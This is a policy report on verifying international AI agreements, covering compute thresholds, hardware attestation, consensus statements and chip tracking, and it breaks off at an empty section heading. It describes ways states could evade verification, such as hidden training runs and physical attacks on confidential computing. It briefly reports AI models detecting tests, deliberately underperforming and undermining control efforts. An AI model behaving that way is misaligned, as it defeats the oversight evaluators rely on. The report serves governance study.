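# Verifying international AI commitments: what consensus documents ask for and how ready the methods are

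## What it means to verify an AI commitment

In international agreements, verification means giving one party evidence that another is keeping an agreed rule, so that the first party does not have to rely on trust. States have used it in nuclear arms control for decades. It is new for artificial intelligence (AI), and scientists' statements and international reports increasingly call for it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board understands AI verification as the ability to independently confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that states may find an agreement politically feasible only if they can tell whether the others comply.

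Two rival states might agree that each will notify the other of any training run on its territory that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each state would then want evidence that the notices it receives are correct, meaning that the runs happened as described, and complete, meaning that no run went unreported. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, divides its work in the same way, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework on that division. Completeness is harder to verify. A quarter without notices may mean that nobody trained such a model or that somebody did and hid it, and an undeclared run could take place in a hidden facility or in a known one that has declared other work.

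### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Both terms come from computer security. In the notification agreement, each state is both prover and verifier. A company may do the computing, but its government is accountable for it. The states may also delegate the checking to a third party, as they do with the IAEA.

The prover starts with most of the advantages. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of whether electricity readings can expose hidden work, describes a typical case. The prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier sees only its power draw over time. The verifier must also assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. Other methods make their own assumptions, and a prover who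 wants to cheat will target those first.

A check can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, and reducing missed violations usually increases false alarms. Suppose a state has 100 declared data centres that each report monthly, and a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest reports. That makes 1,200 reports and about 12 false alarms a year. If the state also hides one violation, which the test has a 90 per cent chance of catching, the verifier will get about 13 alarms that year, at most one of them real. Each alarm can have serious consequences between rivals. The responses that Baker and colleagues list range from a request for clarification, through focused investigations and a temporary halt of the computers, to partial penalties.

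Repeating a check can raise the chance of catching a violation. If the months are independent, a 20 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run in any one month becomes 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74 per cent, over six months. They may well not be independent, since a trick that evades the check in one month will probably work in later months. The prover can also choose where to cheat, so Baker and colleagues reason that a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

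Full access would settle many of these doubts, but provers are unlikely to grant it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training data and code are nearly as sensitive. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that states fear a rival will find weaknesses in their military or industrial systems, and companies fear losing their lead over competitors. The verifier also has secrets to protect, because a test of whether a model could help build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass them.

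Much of the technical work therefore aims to let a computer examine the secret material and release only a verdict. A yes or no carries one bit of information, while a large model's weights can fill terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some of the data.

### Why the checks follow the computation

Developers use computers for AI in two ways. Training produces or changes a model's weights. Inference runs a finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Both need AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections.

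Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measure how much computation a job took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a machine works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts how lawmakers have used both. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on large training runs and on computing clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s.

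A rough calculation converts FLOP into chip-hours. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number formats common in training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10^26 FLOP take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. That would keep 30,000 chips busy for a little over three months. A verifier can therefore try to check compliance with the notification rule by counting chips and the hours they run.

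Software is hard to monitor because a copy fits on a disk, and intent leaves no physical trace. Ansari gives three properties that set computation apart: it is detectable, because training needs large, power-hungry installations; excludable, because governments can restrict access to chips; and quantifiable in FLOP. The concentrated supply chain also helps, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead but preferred chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space.

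The comparison with nuclear arms control supports this choice up to a point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside and carried a different warhead configuration. Trained experts could resolve such cases by checking physical measurements against an objective standard. No comparable measurement yet shows whether an AI system will behave harmfully.

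Chips are also a worse target than uranium in one respect, because a verifier who finds them learns little about what they are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material. The same processors can be used for a chatbot, a weather model or a forbidden training run.

A count of FLOP also does not measure danger. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing thresholds apply only to training, although developers can now get more capability from a finished model by letting it reason longer or try many answers. Training and inference are becoming harder to separate, because developers increasingly use inference to generate data for the next round of training. A state could comply fully with the notification agreement and still surprise its rival with a very capable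 system.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in almost every proposal. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. Designers aim to make it infeasible to recover the file from its hash, or to find a second file with the same hash.

In a commitment, the prover publishes the hash of a training record now and reveals the record later, perhaps only inside a secure room. The verifier then recomputes the hash to check whether anyone has altered the record in between. In practice, the prover adds a secret random number to the record before hashing it, so that the verifier cannot guess the contents by hashing likely candidates. The idea is older than AI verification. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2019 design by Philippe, Glaser and Felten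 for a "cryptographic escrow" of treaty declarations.

A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer uses a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an AI chip holds such a private key, it can sign reports about itself. Whoever extracts the key can sign false reports that appear to come from the chip.

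A prover can use these tools to commit to and sign an invented training record as easily as an accurate one. The cryptography makes later changes to the record detectable, but verifiers need other evidence to show that the record matches what the chips did.

### How far a method has come

Proposals for AI verification range from sketches to products on sale, and four maturity grades keep them apart.

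| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A design only | Training runs that start only after several governments sign cryptographically; Ansari found no prototype |
| Demonstrated | Works in a published experiment | Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use |
| Piloted | Tried on real AI hardware in realistic conditions | A confidential safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined |
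| Deployed | In routine use for some purpose | Confidential computing, which protects customers' data in the cloud |

Adversarial testing, in which people try to defeat the method and record what happens, is a separate kind of test. The recognition software in the table identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari notes that nobody had systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. That case matters most for a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of methods, also lists active concealment among its limitations as under-investigated, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

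Even a deployed method may be unfit for use between rivals. Confidential computing runs work in a hardware-protected area that should keep out even the machine's owner. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records on a cloud company's computers without revealing the records to the company. Before sending any data, the customer can request an attestation, a statement signed by the device about its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature as available on three generations of AI chips.

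The vendors openly state that their protections do not cover some physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks and basic physical attacks among the threats the design addresses, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The NVIDIA chips also depend on protections in an AMD or Intel central processor. In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that they had used physical access to a server's memory connection to compromise encrypted data while the machine was running. AMD's bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no planned mitigation because the product is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

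The hospital may reasonably accept this, because the cloud company has contracts and a reputation to lose, and its guards keep strangers away from the servers. Under the notification agreement, however, the prover owns the building and employs the guards, so it can take a server apart at leisure. It also has a motive to make the hardware sign false statements. Harack thinks today's confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

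Scher and Thiergart write that such an effort might involve physical access to the chips, the most advanced state hackers and possibly billions of dollars for evasion. They aim to make cheating much harder, though not impossible, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Ansari likewise distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. A state laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but doing so to thousands is implausible. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacturing is a greater worry because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard, meaning that an attack should leave marks that a later inspection can find.

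Two published rating scales resemble the maturity grades, which record only what exists today, but they measure different things. Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible a method would be to build. "High" means that they know of no major technological hurdle, "Medium" that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year, and "Low" that the project is technically very hard or politically intractable. They rate locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers "High", although it still needs two to four years of work. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

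Ansari's four-step scale, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative", comes closer because it follows the technology readiness levels that engineers use. However, its top step includes both functional prototypes and systems in production, so it covers both piloted and deployed methods. Ansari later applied the scale to twenty methods for verifying inference, where the top step required only that some commercial basis for the method be in production. Each rating applied to a named adversary, and no method was rated adequate against a highly capable state. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty methods, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step lower.

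## What the consensus documents ask for

Most requests for AI verification have come from scientists. Some of their documents urge governments to act, while others only list research priorities or review evidence, and none binds a state or a company. Governments and companies have also issued declarations and promises, mostly in the autumn of 2026, but with less detail about outside checks.

### Scientists' statements, research agendas and reviews

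The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. At their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and staff of two AI developers, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI.

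The signatories asked for research into techniques that would let states check whether developers' safety claims are true. The techniques would first cover a developer's test results and the safeguards it promises in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. States might later use them to check that other governments enforce the agreed safety rules and accurately declare their large training runs. For comprehensive verification, the signatories named independent audits, audit trails kept by software, and mechanisms on AI chips.

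The Venice signatories wanted states to require by law that, before a developer releases a model, outside auditors get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. Such an audit depends more on legal powers and skilled people than on new technology. The signatories were more cautious about checks between states, which they wrote "may" become possible, and about comprehensive verification, which could "eventually" take place. To make these possible, they proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which should grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. They also wanted international teams to stress-test the verification methods. To enforce global standards, they suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

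In April 2025 Singapore hosted a larger meeting on research priorities. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives and that leaders from 11 countries attended, including the United States and China. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which proposes research rather than policy. Its topics include audit techniques, secure facilities for evaluating models, and the science of measuring AI risk.

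Readers of the Singapore documents can easily misunderstand "verification". The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), defines it in the glossary as justifying or guaranteeing that a system meets its specification. An engineer who proves that a program does what its designers intended has verified it in this sense, even if nobody outside the company sees the proof. Verifying an agreement, by contrast, requires evidence that a distrustful outsider would accept.

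IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025. Hinton, Yao, Bengio and the other signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future, according to the newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive also signed. The signatories called for safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, and for research into systems that are safe by design. They also called for global, verifiable red lines that AI behaviour must not cross, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

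In Shanghai, the signatories wanted to verify how AI systems behave. This is harder than checking claims that developers and states make, such as a test score or a declared training run, which is mostly what the Venice signatories had asked about. The organisers name no technique for verifying behaviour in their summary of the Shanghai statement.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both civil society organisations, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed.

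The signatories did not agree on which red lines to draw. The campaign gives examples without endorsing any, and warns that its explanatory answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Those answers describe a treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable ways of verifying compliance and an independent oversight body. A technical body modelled on the IAEA could write standard auditing protocols and check companies and countries against them. The organisers suggest that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could do part of this job, but do not explain what its auditors would measure.

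The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers manage them. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, which gives the report unusual standing. According to the report, the independent experts had full discretion over its content. Australia's Department of Industry notes on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The governments that nominated panel members have therefore not asked for verification by backing the report.

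The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a statement about a more immediate danger. Its signatories expected that within a year non-state attackers with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and that biological misuse would follow. The statement, printed in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), uses "verification" only for confirming users' identities and proving that code is correct, and does not mention verifying agreements between states.

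Several of the London proposals would still need checking. The signatories want governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want a legal compact for this because they consider voluntary commitments alone insufficient. They also want each of the leading AI countries to build its own capacity to evaluate models, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. That capacity would help a government supervise companies on its own territory, but the statement does not cover how a government would learn whether a rival enforces the same thresholds. The subject may explain this omission, since states have less reason to suspect each other when the attacker they all fear is a criminal group.

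The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, covers verification between states in more technical detail. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei and officials from several governments, all in their individual capacities. Casper and Mindermann say it is "not a policy document", but they list hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to AI hardware, among a few research directions that matter in every policy area. Their reason is that companies or even states could use these mechanisms to prove they are keeping commitments without exposing trade secrets.

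According to the section on control, such hardware could report who is running what, where, and how much. Regulators, auditors and the other parties to an international agreement could rely on these reports "given trusted hardware". That condition is the main difficulty for a treaty between rivals, because the party proving its compliance owns the hardware. Casper and Mindermann list more ordinary unfinished work for engineers, who have to make the mechanisms efficient, and for operators, who have to fit them into existing data centres.

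In the section on societal resilience, Casper and Mindermann recommend research into monitoring chips and cloud services, which could show who uses computing power, where, and for what. They write that such monitoring could play a unique role in verifying international agreements if implemented successfully. But they also caution that adversaries can get around most methods for monitoring the AI ecosystem and that large gaps in implementation remain. On this report's scale, that puts the methods at the proposed or demonstrated stage, and they have yet to pass adversarial testing.

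The section also discusses internal use of AI models, which most of the other documents overlook. Developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, to write code, run research and supervise other AI systems. A rule that applies only on public release would not cover this use. Casper and Mindermann list the lack of awareness about internal use as a potential barrier to international agreements. They suggest secure infrastructure to let outside authorities learn about internal uses that cross legal thresholds.

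Five of these documents involve the same three scientists, so they should not count as five separate findings that verification is necessary or possible. Bengio, Yao and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the Venice, Shanghai and London statements and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and they sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Their persistence has kept verification on the agenda, and it matters that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can sign the same text.

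### Promises by companies and governments

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading developers pledged to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Several leading companies have adopted internal frameworks with such limits. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* point out that the companies define critical capabilities differently, and that these definitions would need harmonising and strengthening.

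Outside checks became more prominent in the autumn of 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be in place before they have common standards to audit against.

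An auditor hired under this arrangement would work for the company it audits. Investors accept similar arrangements in financial accounting because courts and regulators can punish an auditor who signs false accounts. A foreign government cannot punish an American auditor this way, so it would probably want to choose the auditor, or at least question the evidence, before relying on the result.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, whose rivalry creates most of the demand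 for verification, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

Two further proposals came later that month. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The timing shows how far governments were from the treaty on red lines that campaigners had wanted by the end of 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks among its planned subjects. Both proposals invite countries to negotiate, and negotiators would still have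 to decide who does the checking and what the checkers may see.

### Chinese statements on verifiable safety

Chinese leaders have often spoken about keeping AI under human control, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the US research nonprofit MIRI, collects their statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN called for stronger detection and evaluation throughout an AI system's life. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent a loss of control. China has also supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The memo includes no official request for foreign verification of Chinese systems, and no official proposal that China verify anyone else's.

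The closest official text is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference in Shanghai released in July 2025. Its safety proposals include shared platforms for AI safety tests and mutual recognition of the results. Under mutual recognition, a country would have to trust another's tests unless it could also observe or repeat them. Concordia AI found the plan's practical effect uncertain because the conference issued it rather than China's central government, and nobody named the bodies that would carry it out.

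By July 2025, twenty-two Chinese companies had also made voluntary commitments, including to set up safety teams, test their models and be transparent about them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, coordinates the scheme. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, the academy planned to put the promises into practice through disclosure, testing and validation. Concordia AI judged that the disclosures to date were too generic to show what any single company does. The director of the academy's AI institute also signed the Shanghai statement on verifiable red lines.

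Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a much more explicit case for checking in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust, the reverse of the usual advice. During the Cold War, the two sides used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests before a model is released. After release, tamper-evident records should show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm such facts without seeing the model's weights or data.

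Dong also describes how the same evidence can look different to Beijing and Washington. To Beijing, an evaluation system based on US companies' closed models is inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in even a sincere safety pledge without external verification. Dong concludes that rivals must design the checks jointly and run them continuously, assuming that states may try to evade them. He accepts that the tools and rules are at an early stage and that cryptography will not determine where the red lines should be. Dong is giving one scholar's opinion, not Chinese policy, but he calls for much the same research as the Venice statement.

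### From requests to checkable claims

The parties to an agreement have to turn phrases like "independent oversight" and "verifiable safety" into true-or-false claims about particular chips, training runs or models before a verifier can check them. Six such claims cover most of the documents' requests about computation.

1. The chips are where their owner declared them to be. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes location among the facts that hardware might report. Other claims often depend on this one, because a verifier who does not know that a chip exists cannot ask what it did.

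2. No undeclared training run above an agreed threshold took place. The Venice signatories wanted states to be able to check declarations of significant training runs. Even accurate declarations are of limited use if a state can leave its most important run off the list.

3. Certain chips do only inference. No document makes this request in so many words, but it follows from the Venice proposal for a long-term regime to prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models. A state that stops training such models will want to keep running the ones it already has, and its rivals will want evidence that the same chips are not training new ones.

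4. A training run followed its declared code and data. The London signatories, for example, want developers of openly downloadable models to research and introduce filters that remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. A developer can announce that it has done so, and an outsider would need a way to connect the filtered data to the finished model.

5. The evaluation results are authentic. This means that the named test ran on the named model, under the reported conditions, and produced the reported score. The Venice signatories put this among the first things that states should be able to check.

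6. The deployed model is the tested one. Otherwise a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and release another. Dong's records of which model ran would address this claim, and such records could cover internal use too.

Different agreements need different claims. For the notification agreement between two states, the first two matter most, and the fourth helps show that a notice describes the run correctly. An agreement to test models before release needs the fifth and sixth. If the parties want assurance that nobody avoided the tests by training a model in secret, they also need the second.

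The second claim, that the declarations are complete, is the hardest to establish. Inspectors can estimate how many declarations are false by visiting a random sample of declared data centres, but those visits cannot show that there are no undeclared ones. Evidence for that has to come from sources outside the declarations, such as chip sales records or satellite images.

Negotiators would also have to agree on definitions. A developer could stay under a training threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, so the rule must define when separate runs count as one. A rule that allows only inference is also weaker than it sounds, because the outputs can be used as training data.

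The sixth claim needs similar care because, as Casper and Mindermann note, test results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around a model. With the same weights, a system may refuse a dangerous request when a company's filter is in place and answer it when the filter is removed. A verifier who compares only the weights would confirm that the models match, although the systems behave differently. The agreement would have to cover the whole configuration and specify which updates are large enough to require new tests.

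### Red lines on behaviour

Few of the proposed red lines can be fully expressed as claims of this kind. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* divides its examples into prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours. The uses include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. The behaviours include self-replicating without human authorisation, helping with weapons of mass destruction, and continuing to operate when humans need to shut the system down.

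Computation provides almost no evidence of what an AI system is used for. A chip that processes camera images for mass surveillance does the same arithmetic as one that counts cars for a traffic authority. A government could prove where every chip is, which model each one runs and how much work it does, and still be breaking a rule against mass surveillance. The evidence would have to come from laws, contracts, military procedures and people who know how officials use the system.

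Some of the best-supported red lines are of this type. Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Neither side could confirm the other's compliance by counting chips, because software that advises on a launch could run on a few machines in a military bunker. UNESCO's 193 member states have also endorsed a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which would be just as hard to check from a data centre's records.

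Verifying computation can settle part of the question of whether a model has a prohibited behaviour. Suppose that states prohibit models that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. A developer has a model tested for this ability and reports that it failed every attempt. A verifier might confirm that the results are authentic and that the deployed system is the one tested. This would prevent the developer from inventing the score or switching the model, but it would not show whether the test was good enough to find the ability.

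Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something forbidden in one of every 100,000 situations, a set of 10,000 independent, realistic tests has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing, because (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is about 0.90. The same model would do the forbidden thing about ten times a day if it answered a million comparable requests daily. More tests would help only if they resembled the situations in which the behaviour occurs.

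The arithmetic also holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and that this makes the results less trustworthy. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In either case, the conclusion that the model is safe could be wrong even though the test records would be authentic.

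States can replace a red line on behaviour with a measurable substitute, such as a limit on training computation. The substitute is easier to verify, but it covers a different set of systems. A specialised biological model might cross the red line with little training, while a large model trained on harmless material might not come close to it. Negotiators would have to judge whether being more certain about compliance is worth identifying dangerous systems less precisely.

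The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an encouraging precedent. The convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and its inspectors deal with substances they can identify and weigh. By contrast, a year after the Shanghai signatories called for verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, the 2026 Singapore Consensus still lists defining clear and operational red lines for loss of control as a research priority.

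## Finding data centres and counting their chips

To find out how many AI chips a state has and where they are, a verifier would start with the state's own declaration. In the procedure Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These inspections could begin at once if states allowed them, and newer chips might one day report their own location instead. Neither approach covers a data centre that the state has not declared.

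To check for undeclared chips and data centres, verifiers can use factory and sales records to estimate how many chips exist, and satellite images and electricity data to find the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, secret sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one.

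Wasil and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that such evidence should provide reliable warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

### Tracking new chips

Advanced AI chips depend on equipment and components that very few companies can supply, as Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and no company matches its scale or yield in advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit.

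Nearly every new chip passes through a few known factories before anyone can buy it. Monitors could record each chip there and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared data centre. A chip registry would store these records, including each chip's owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry, but only three include factory inspections. Without inspections, the registry would depend on the manufacturers' own figures.

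Koopmanschap and Barten also propose that states refuse chip transfers to unmonitored sites by default and halt production at any factory that monitors cannot track. They consider this technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. They leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections aside. The whole scheme is only at the "proposed" level of the maturity scale.

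Monitors would also need access to Chinese factories. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by rated speed. In a comparison of the two companies, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Chip production would still be concentrated, but a growing share of it would be in China, one of the states under verification.

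Chips already sold are harder to track, because owners can move or resell them and no treaty has required anyone to keep records. Even the first sale may not reveal who ends up with the chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else.

### The best public count

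Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to reconstruct these records. Its researchers estimate total chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and divide the total among owners. In a separate catalogue, they match chips to particular data centres. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but had placed only 15 per cent in identified facilities.

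Those totals measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as about 2.3 million units. An inspector with a registry would also need the number of physical chips.

The 15 per cent is also out of date. It matches the catalogue's coverage at its launch in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the latest figure, 46 per cent on 3 December, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

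Analysts learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media. They then check satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Construction permits often list the number and capacity of the generators. Drone video and thermal images sometimes show whether a site is running.

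When the number of chips is unpublished, researchers usually estimate it from the cooling equipment. They infer from the cooling capacity how much power the computers can use, then divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model used the fans' size to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

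Mistakes can be larger when the researchers misidentify the equipment. They mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, so their model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The model does not cover some standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious external cooling.

A site's computing capacity also depends on the type of chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW. For Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI estimates about 1.48 million H100-equivalents from 1,246 MW, which is two and a half times as much capacity per megawatt. A verifier who knew a site's exact power but not its type of chip could therefore misjudge its capacity by that factor.

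Another state would want to repeat the count before relying on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methodology but does not detail how to analyse the images.

The catalogue's coverage is thin in China, where an agreement between rivals would need it. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because an announced project may never open and Epoch AI gives priority to large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity,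 excluding smuggled chips. The catalogue could therefore miss most of China's capacity even if it covered most of the world's.

Knowing who owns 78 per cent of the chips does not always reveal which country they are in, since a company may keep its chips in several. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these, which they use as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Many of the "other" owners are ordinary organisations, and Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects and national laboratories among them.

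A bound of a million H100-equivalents is still loose. Epoch AI removed about a million from its total in April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" group. That error was about as large as the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten were trying to bound.

### What smuggling shows about the records

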